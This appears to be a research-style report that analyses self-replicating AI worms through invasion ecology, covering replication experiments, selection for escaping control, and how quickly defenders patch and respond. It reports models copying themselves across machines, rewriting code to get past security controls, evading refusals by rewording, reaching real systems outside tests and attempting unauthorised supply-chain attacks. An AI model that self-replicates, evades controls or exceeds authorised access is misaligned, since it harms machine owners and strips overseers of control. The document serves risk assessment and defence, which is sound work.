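The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had software to detect or block intruders. The researchers had also written tools that handled much of the copying. With these tools, the worm set up a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. To save equipment, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs, so the real spread might be slower. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

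### Cheap household devices

A worm that could run on cheap household devices would not be limited to servers with GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters, a common measure of size, got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

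Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two further tests. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. Together the boxes could run the model, but at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes.

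In the other test, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers they had set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models, which might fit on household devices, could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They expect the number of copies of such a worm to double in days, but nobody has observed this growth.

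Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the models were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right that the test does not show a worm breaking into a secured device, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. But their forecast is only about whether small models will soon be able to carry out the copying. The test did not measure how many real devices those models could get into.

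### Has an AI worm spread outside a laboratory?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI model has copied itself from machine to machine outside a controlled test. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Real attacks have included parts of the process. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a Claude model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack operations, but the model did not install copies of itself. In 2017, WannaCry, an ordinary worm, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days without human help, but it could only use weaknesses that its makers had chosen in advance.

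*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates autonomous replication as "speculative". This rating is based on two studies from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models that succeeded in 2026. However, the review's main reservation also applies to the newer experiments, none of which shows a model continuing to replicate while it has to acquire resources and evade detection.

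It is also uncertain whether a model would start to spread unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. The model in a worm does not need this tendency if a person supplies the instruction. In the chain across three continents, each copy passed the original instruction to the next.

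### Does imperfect control select for escape?

A population can change as it spreads. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, sets out their argument that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape that control. Pests have evolved resistance to pesticides in this way, and bacteria to antibiotics.

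Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a worm, and ten of them have a change that makes them harder to find. Each week, defenders remove 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the altered ones, and the survivors then multiply back to 10,000. The altered copies' share of the population rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent after one week, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. This selection would not happen if defenders removed every copy.

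Müller and colleagues expect that people who breed AI deliberately will also run into trouble. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, because the traits they wanted, such as more meat, did not help the animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and evading control. AI would not have to surpass human intelligence to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts with no intelligence at all. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete, central control over AI reproduction.

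The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry had already argued in 2025 that natural selection need not make AI selfish. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had predicted that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. People choose which AI systems to develop further, and they can choose obedient and unaggressive ones, as breeders of domestic animals have done. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, Boudry applied the same reasoning to the *PNAS* paper and concluded that we are further from the dangerous scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest.

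Müller and colleagues, like Friederich and Boudry, distinguish AI whose reproduction people control from AI that reproduces in an open environment without them. Friederich and Boudry agree that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger if they were superintelligent. They disagree with Müller and colleagues mainly about how likely AI is to go feral. Domestication makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since domestic cats went feral on Macquarie Island and Little Barrier Island. An AI worm would already be out of its developers' control, so arguments about how carefully they had selected it would be much less reassuring.

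No experiment has yet shown a worm evolving to escape control. Selection needs copies that differ and pass on their differences, and exact copies of the same weights don't vary. But Guan and colleagues saw their worm sometimes rewrite its own code to get past local security controls, and a copy could pass on such a change. Seven generations is also very few for selection to act on, though a worm that copied itself every hour would go through that many in a working day.

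### What corresponds to what

We can match most of the terms from invasion ecology to something in the spread of an AI worm.

| Invading species | AI worm |
|---|---|
| Native range | The developer's servers, where staff can monitor the model and switch it off |
| Hosts or habitat | Machines that the worm can enter and use |
| Carrying capacity | The number of such machines it can reach |
| Generation time | The time a copy takes to produce another working copy |
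| Native species | The legitimate programs on those machines, and the people who depend on them |
| Natural enemies | Security teams, defensive AI and perhaps rival worms |

Enemy release has a fairly close equivalent in AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, limit how fast a customer uses the model, and cut off an account. None of these controls applies to an open-weight model on stolen machines. Many models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and this control stays with the weights when they are copied. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 first-step trials. But Air and colleagues found that rewording the request could get round these refusals, and further training can remove them. As with invading species, escaping controls helps a model spread only if those controls were holding it back, so it does little for a model that cannot complete the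 copying.

The worm's carrying capacity depends on how many machines are vulnerable, within reach and able to support it. A smaller model that worked equally well could run on more machines, so it would have a larger carrying capacity. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, but the worm could also use the others, because copies on weaker machines sent their requests to copies on stronger ones. Tawny crazy ants similarly share food between nests.

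Self-spreading AI has far shorter generation times than any plant or animal in the invasion literature. Air and colleagues put the time to make one copy at 30 to 60 minutes on servers chosen for the purpose. But for household devices, Anthropic estimates a doubling time measured in days. A worm that doubled every three days would spread about as fast as Covid-19 did early in the European epidemic.

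Spreading AI least resembles an invading species in the harm done to native species. Guam's flycatcher is extinct, but people can usually wipe an infected computer and reinstall its software. Lasting harm would mostly fall on people who relied on the machines while they were out of use. In 2017, WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and later that year the NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion of damage.

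### Where the analogy fails

The people who maintain the machines a worm infects can also redesign them. Rabbits needed several generations to evolve resistance to the myxoma virus, whereas a software company can write one patch and send it to every machine that runs its program, including machines the worm has never reached. This lowers the worm's carrying capacity without removing any existing copies, which no predator or parasite can do.

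A patch protects only the machines on which people install it. The patch for the weakness that WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the attack. Each patch also does less against an AI worm, because the worm can look for a different weakness. Guan and colleagues gave their worm public information about weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Cheap household devices may be the hardest to protect with patches, since their owners may not know they need them and some makers may never issue any.

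Copies can also get their weights from a public source. In most of Palisade's successful trials, the model sent the weights directly from one machine to the next. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website that hosts open-weight models, although nobody had suggested this. Deleting every copy of an AI worm would leave its model available for download, and anyone who still had the rest of the software could start again. An invader eradicated from an island can return only if somebody or something brings it back. Plants that leave seeds in the soil are a closer comparison, but people can eventually exhaust those seeds. The website could block downloads to suspicious machines, but this would not stop a worm that carries its own weights.

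Finally, much of the variation among copies is not random. Organisms usually have to wait for a useful mutation, and they rarely pass on through their genes what they have learned. Müller and colleagues expect AI to inherit acquired traits and to improve itself by design. Anthropic's researchers saw a simple form of this when small models left notes for later copies. The success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, although the weights did not change. In Guan and colleagues' network, a copy that found a password shared it with all the others, so a discovery could spread through the population within a single generation.

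Invading plants and animals may need decades to adapt to a new region, so their rate of evolution is a poor guide to how fast a worm could change. But copies that share the same weights may share the same flaws, much like the genetically similar crazy ants. A defender who finds a reliable way to confuse or detect one copy of a model might be able to use it against many others.

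## Would defenders and defensive AI act as accumulating enemies?

People defend computers in several ways. Each has a rough ecological counterpart, but only some resemble an enemy attacking an invader. In the growth equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN, patching mainly lowers K, the number of machines a worm can use, while removing copies raises h, the death rate.

| Defence | Ecological counterpart | Effect on the worm |
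|---|---|---|
| Patching software, or proving it free of certain flaws | Host resistance | Fewer machines to enter |
| Detecting and removing copies | Predation | Higher death rate |
| Hosting providers cutting off machines or accounts | Loss of habitat | Fewer copies, and fewer machines to run on |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Learning by the native community | Shorter response lag in places it has not reached |

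Threat intelligence (descriptions of attacks and the traces they leave) about a worm can reach thousands of organisations within minutes, whereas each population of fish has to discover a new seaweed for itself.

Two partial defences can together stop a worm that neither would stop alone. Suppose the number of copies would double every day if every machine were vulnerable and no copies were removed, which gives a growth rate r of 0.69 per day. Defenders remove each copy after three days on average, a removal rate h of 0.33 per day, so the worm still grows. Suppose also that owners have patched a share p of the machines, and the copies try machines at random. Patching slows growth before removals to r × (1 − p), and the worm declines once p exceeds 1 − h/r, which here is 52 per cent. If removal took ten days, owners would have to patch 86 per cent. The threshold would be higher for a worm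 that could pick out unpatched machines before attacking them.

### Why defenders might win

Defenders own the machines, so they can see which programs should be running, disconnect an infected computer and rebuild it from a clean copy. One team's fix can protect millions of machines.

Defenders can also use the same AI models as attackers, or better ones. A worm that carries its own model needs published or stolen weights. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore have a few months to fix weaknesses before a worm could carry a model as good. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since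 February 2026.

Before any of these models existed, the security researcher Chris Rohlf concluded in *AI Replication* (2024) that AI was extremely unlikely to replicate autonomously in the short to medium term. He reasoned that a model would need computing power, memory and storage, which it could buy with earned or stolen money or take by breaking into other people's machines. He thought a model could earn enough online to keep itself running, but that crime would attract the police and security researchers. The models of the time could not break into machines, and an attacker working from outside usually can't study a target closely enough to find its flaws.

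The experiments of 2026 have made Rohlf's view of what models can do out of date. His explanation of why ordinary worms became rarer after the 2000s is still useful, because some of the causes would also hold back an AI worm. Owners now patch faster, and security teams are better at detecting worms and work together to shut them down. Other causes would help less. Rohlf notes that the internet has become more varied, which hampers a worm that carries one fixed attack, but an AI worm can devise a different attack for each kind of machine. He also says that attackers came to prefer stealth to noisy worms. That preference may be weakening, since Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that attackers who use AI hacking agents give up stealth for speed, but noisy attacks also give defenders more to detect.

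Rohlf expected AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers only marginally, because people would use it to find flaws and fix them. Finding flaws has gone very well. Project Glasswing gives selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from general release. Anthropic reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software alone and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, have checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

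Fixing the flaws has been much slower. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and projects can fix flaws without telling Anthropic. But the company had already said in May that open-source maintainers had become a major bottleneck, as Help Net Security reported.

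Organisations with more staff or money seem to do better. Anthropic says its business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security tool, according to CyberScoop. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 in October 2026 alone. These totals count the fixes developers have written. They don't measure how many machines have installed those fixes, which a worm's carrying capacity depends on.

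A more thorough approach is formal verification, which means proving that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. This used to take experts years. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

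The proofs build on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds libraries huge numbers of inputs to see whether they crash. Such testing can only sample the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them up to a stated limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the project's small test programs will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

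A correct proof gives software a kind of resistance that no host in nature has. The myxoma virus evolved in response to resistant rabbits, but a worm can't evolve around a correct proof, though it can still attack something the proof leaves out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does formal verification, stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only the properties its authors specified, and only for their model of the program. They say proving has become easy enough that the difficulty now lies in choosing the right specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method overall but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

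Proofs about crashes also don't help against a worm that logs in with a stolen password. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### Why defence may fall short

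The best evidence that hardening a network is not enough comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier test networks, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

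The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. In ecological terms, Zero Energy tested host resistance without predators, so it can't show how the models would have fared against defenders hunting them. The models had to take over a network, which is harder than some of what a worm does, but they didn't have to install copies of themselves.

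An adaptive worm can look for another weakness after a patch, and other copies can retry a machine that resisted the first copy. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 30 have a 96 per cent chance. Copies of the same model may tend to fail in the same way, which would lower these figures.

AI companies cannot stop a worm by closing accounts if it runs its model on captured machines. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter on AI research, points out that Guan and colleagues' worm also had no central server to shut down. Hosting providers could disconnect the infected machines they rent out, but not machines in people's homes and offices.

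Many devices never receive a patch. A neglected router or TV box that keeps working while infected could act like the frogs that tolerate the chytrid fungus, keeping the worm in circulation and reinfecting machines that defenders have just cleaned. Recent attacks suggest that there are plenty of neglected machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Human criminals and spies carried out these attacks using AI agents, which are not worms. But the attacks exploited only known weaknesses, which owners had left open during a year when developers were issuing patches at record rates. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's explanation that what has changed is how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers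 can work.

Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues this in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, which Martin's September article summarises. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, and automated systems learn and act well on such signals. Defence often has no such signal, since an uneventful week may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

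Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He thinks organisations can begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, but that nobody should rely on autonomous defence yet. The NCSC is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

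This objection applies most strongly to automated removal, the defence that most resembles predation. It applies less to using AI to find flaws, because developers can test a patch before they release it. So far, AI has improved host resistance more than any other defence, and there is much less evidence that it can act as a predator.

### White blood cells and the Welchia worm

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects the internet to become a complex ecology of attacking and defending AI agents. He suggests that people may need to release their own agents to act as white blood cells against hostile ones.

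A defensive agent that a company runs on its own network, with permission to remove hostile software, is like a white blood cell patrolling the body it belongs to. The main danger is the one Chismon describes, that the agent attacks healthy systems by mistake. An agent that moves across the internet and enters any machine where it suspects a worm is closer to biological control, since its makers would be releasing it onto other people's machines.

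Someone tried the second approach in August 2003. That month, the Blaster worm began spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for about four weeks earlier. A week later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

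Welchia searched for new targets by sending floods of small messages to see which addresses answered, and this traffic choked many networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It entered machines whether or not Blaster was on them, so it also harmed computers that Blaster had never reached. Like the cane toads, Welchia did much of its harm to things other than its target, but unlike the toads it did attack the target and had a built-in end date.

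The law is now an obstacle for most people who might try again. The United States and Britain both make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and neither has a general exception for people who mean to help. Governments can sometimes get permission. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States and delete hidden programs through which hackers could control them. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaw, so the owners still had to patch their servers. A court's approval also normally applies only within its own country, whereas a worm like Palisade's can cross three borders in an afternoon.

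### Host-specificity tests for a defensive agent

Host tests for an insect meant to control a weed start with the weed's closest relatives. The closest relatives of an AI worm are legitimate programs that behave like one, such as tools that scan networks, copy software between machines, install AI models or let technicians control computers remotely. A tester would run the defensive agent on networks full of these programs, then on machines where an error would do the most harm, such as hospital equipment and factory controllers. Broad coverage matters because nearly all the unpredicted attacks by insects released against weeds were on plants that nobody had tested.

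The agent would have to make very few mistakes. Suppose a worm has infected 1,000 of a million machines. An agent that finds 95 per cent of the infections and wrongly removes a legitimate program from 0.1 per cent of the clean machines would make 950 correct removals and 999 mistaken ones. For only one removal in a hundred to be mistaken, its error rate on clean machines would have to be about 0.001 per cent. The problem gets worse as the worm becomes rarer, so an agent that is useful overall at the peak of a boom might do net harm near the end.

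A test would also have to show that the agent stays where its owners put it. In a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A candidate insect that strayed from its target plant this readily would not be released from quarantine. The researchers had given these agents offensive tasks, though, so agents built for defence might behave better.

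The NCSC gives defenders five criteria for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A defensive agent that copies itself does badly on at least reach and reversibility, because its spread is hard to limit and withdrawing it means finding every copy. An agent that each owner installs and can remove avoids both problems, but it never reaches the machines that nobody looks after.

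### If one AI displaces another

Suppose a worm has infected 600 of 1,000 machines, and a rival worm takes over 590 of them. The first worm's infections have fallen by 98 per cent, but 600 machines are still infected. This would be over-invasion, as when quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels. It happened with software in 2004, when versions of the Netsky worm deleted rival worms from the computers they infected.

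People would be better off only if whatever displaced the worm returned control of the machines to their owners. An agent that removes the worm, closes the way in and then deletes itself would do this, as Welchia was supposed to. So would an agent that stays on the machine but answers to the owner, although the owner would then depend on its supplier. A rival worm that closes the way in behind it might leave the owner worse off, because the machine would become harder to recover. To tell these outcomes apart, defenders should count the machines that owners control as well as the surviving copies of the first worm.

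### Evidence that defence can outpace spread

None of the three worm experiments of 2026 included active defenders. The most direct test would release the same worm into identical networks with and without defenders, and record how many copies the worm makes and how many the defenders remove each day. If the number of copies falls even when the worm is scarce and has plenty of machines left to infect, then h exceeds r and defence outpaces spread. A large number of removals would not be enough to show this.

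Researchers could repeat the test with defenders who use a newer model than the worm's, the same model, or no AI, to see how much any success depends on having a newer model. The network should include a realistic proportion of devices that nobody patches. It should also run ordinary business work, so that researchers can count the outages defenders cause as well as the infections they prevent. A defence that stopped the worm by disconnecting half the company would be more like the wolfsnails, which wiped out many native snail species in Polynesia, than the cactus moth, which controlled prickly pear in Australia.

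Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign of accumulating enemies would be a fall in successful attacks through known weaknesses while attackers' models keep improving. The NCSC's reports from the autumn of 2026 describe the opposite trend in Britain.

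## How long do defenders take to respond?

Before defenders can reduce a worm's spread, they have to notice it, understand it, write a fix, install the fix on many machines and clean the infected ones. Together these stages determine the response lag. Security companies and academics publish figures for most of the stages, but nearly all of those figures come from attacks that people carried out in 2025 or earlier. Nobody has measured the response to an AI worm outside a laboratory.

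### Noticing and understanding the spread

The usual measure of detection speed is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024 (Kutscher, 2026). For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases.

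These figures cover the targeted attacks that Mandiant (2026) investigated in 2025. They leave out break-ins that nobody has discovered yet, which would raise the median, and those that victims dealt with alone, which might lower it. They also measure how long each victim took to discover the break-in, whereas only one victim has to notice a worm for the others to be warned. If a worm is in 100 organisations and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing it on the first day, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. A noisy worm would therefore probably be discovered in well under 14 days.

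Defenders might be slow to find a quiet worm on routers and similar equipment, because security software usually can't run on these devices. Kutscher describes a hidden program called BRICKSTORM that stayed on them for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such a program they can no longer work out how it got in.

The second stage, understanding the attack, has no standard measure. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes one example, WannaCry, in detail. The worm checked whether a nonsense web address was live, and if it was, did not encrypt the machine's files. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. This was possible only because the worm's makers had included this check.

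### Writing a fix

*The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that developers took a median of 34 days to create a patch for a known flaw. (A CVE is a numbered public entry for such a flaw.) The figure is based on changes to the program's source code, so it doesn't include the time users take to install the new version.

By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes it a few months later, so the developer can work on a patch in private and may have it ready when the flaw becomes public. At least in open-source software, the patch often isn't ready by then. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites one study of 3,094 flaws in which 26.4 per cent had no patch 30 days after disclosure. In another study, of 686 Python packages, developers fixed about 41 per cent of the flaws only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

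### Installing it widely

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses it to measure patching. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws they had, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

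*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, much lower than Verizon's 43 days. The two figures share some data, because Abbasi writes for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, but they probably measure different things. Abbasi counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon's figure seems to be the time an organisation needs to deal with a flaw on all its machines. A worm needs only one unpatched machine to get into an organisation, so the 43 days may be the better guide to when the organisation is safe. Both figures exclude the time before a flaw is detected and any machines that no scanner checks.

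CISA also sets a deadline for US federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw. In September 2026 it gave them until the 12th to fix three flaws in Cisco, Citrix and Fortinet products, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws* (2026). 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* lists 75 such deadlines in the 60 days before early December. These deadlines show how fast the US government thinks agencies should act, but not how many agencies meet them, and they don't bind anyone else.

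Users patch some software much faster. After attackers began exploiting Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80 per cent of them within 10 days of the patch's release and more than 92 per cent within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months, though they say they lack good recent data. The Exchange case was a well-known emergency, so it may not be typical.

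### The machines that stay unpatched

The median does not show the slow cases, which matter most for a worm that can keep trying. In 2025, 35 per cent of the instances in Abbasi's data were still open four weeks after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent, or 47 million instances, had no near-term prospect of being closed.

If owners closed half of the open instances every nine days, only about 12 per cent would remain after 28 days, and less than 1 per cent after nine weeks. The real curve flattens out far above that. The comparison is rough, because the nine days run from detection and the 28 days from CISA's listing, but other researchers have found the same shape. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) cites measurements of how long flaws stay exploitable and shows mathematically that when the curve declines this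 slowly, a burst of new flaws affects the number of open ones for a long time, even if flaws arrive at random.

The data for periods longer than a year are older. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2015 study in which 90 per cent of users had patched after 129 to 799 days, depending on the program. For the slowest program, one user in ten was still exposed after more than two years.

Delays in patching phones aren't always the owner's fault. *Aftershock* (2026) built working attacks on 17 known Android flaws and checked when the fixes reached Google's Pixel phones. For the eight combinations of flaw and phone that Google had patched, the median delay was 181 days from the original fix. Another nine were still unpatched, typically after at least 154 days. The fixes moved fairly quickly from the Linux developers into Google's shared version of the Android core, but then took a long time to reach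 the phones. Google is rich and maintains its own phones, so makers of cheap household devices are unlikely to do better, and some never issue updates.

### Cleaning infected machines

Cleaning is the stage whose length is hardest to estimate. In a scenario that Halstead and Righetti discuss, the insurer Lloyd's assumed that cleaning would cost $350 per machine but did not estimate how long it would take. Sometimes cleaning is impossible. A Ukrainian official estimated that the NotPetya worm disabled 10 per cent of the country's computers and that about half of those were beyond repair. The BRICKSTORM malware routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups.

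A machine can also remain vulnerable after someone has removed the worm and installed the patch. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) recounts that after the Heartbleed flaw exposed encryption keys on many servers, administrators had to replace the keys and revoke the old certificates as well as install the fix. An AI worm that logs in with passwords can return to a clean machine if nobody has changed them. Verizon examined suppliers' cloud accounts and found that resolving half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

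### What AI has changed since 2025

Attackers have become faster. According to Pogorelec (2026), the security company Rapid7 found in its report on the third quarter of 2026 that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Kutscher gives a mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. But a few very early attacks can produce such a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had a head start on nine of the ten. Both figures also count only flaws that somebody exploited.

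More flaws are also now under attack. CISA had added 324 to its catalogue in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 for 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Exploiting flaws has become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 13 per cent for stolen or guessed login details.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), AI has cut the time to attack from months to hours. But the full analysis found that criminals mostly used AI to write malware for well-known techniques, and less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware used rare ones. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Both data sets end in 2025, before the release of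 the models that broke into AISI's hardest test network, so they may understate AI's current effect.

Defenders also find flaws faster, but fixes lag behind. Of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, about one in eight had a known patch by early November. In 2025, before those reports, the typical organisation in Verizon's data already had 50 per cent more catalogued flaws to fix than a year earlier. Abbasi's figures show that this growth can outweigh faster fixing. Over four years, the share of instances still open after 28 days fell from about 45 to 35 per cent, but their number rose from 31 million to 184 million.

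Abbasi concludes that patching by people has reached its limit and that only automatic patching can close the gap. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Halstead and Righetti reach a similar one with a different argument. They argue that AI helps both sides find flaws, helps attackers write exploits and helps developers write patches, but does much less to get patches installed. They therefore expect the risk of worms to rise in the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model is released. After that, the risk could rise or fall. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, because developers can use the same models to repair software before they sell it, and people replace old software with new.

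One remedy is to give defenders the model first. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters about giving vetted defenders a model four months before it became freely available. The median respondent in both groups thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. Four months is nearly three times the 43-day median, so it would be long enough to fix the typical flaw, but probably not the 9 per cent that stay open indefinitely.

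Defenders can also protect a machine without patching it. *REFN* (2025) describes a system in which AI writes filters that block attacks on a known flaw as they cross the network. Installing a filter takes about one second, and the researchers aimed to protect devices within a day of a flaw becoming known. Such a filter could protect a TV box whose maker has gone out of business, if the box's traffic passes through equipment that somebody manages.

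Organisations could also shorten the installation stage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that they measure how long a critical patch takes to reach every affected machine and set a target for it. The paper accepts that careless updates cause outages, but recommends that companies separate the checks that prevent outages from those that exist only out of habit. The order in which defenders patch machines matters too. According to *Effective Delayed Patching*, most research on this question ignores the time a patch takes to install. If installation takes a week, defenders should start with the machines that the worm will threaten in a week.

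### How response limited WannaCry

Halstead and Righetti use WannaCry to estimate how far a worm could spread if nobody stopped it. Before the researcher registered the web address, the number of infected machines doubled about every 1.2 hours and reached about 230,000 in seven hours. At that rate, the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million computers with a vulnerable version of Windows in another 13 hours, if none had been patched.

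They think this overstates the danger, partly because defenders would have responded. The longer an attack lasts, the more people take their systems offline or install the patch. Growth would also have slowed once the worm had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines, because more of its attempts would have hit machines it already controlled. That would have given defenders more time. They are unsure how much to lower their estimate for these effects, but consider damages above $200 billion less plausible because of them. They use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

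This reassurance has two weak points. Attackers can program a worm to do no visible damage until it has spread widely, which removes the warning. A response that starts within hours can also be too late for a single organisation. NotPetya infected 70 per cent of the computers at Ukraine's post office, even though staff tried to shut the systems down after they discovered it.

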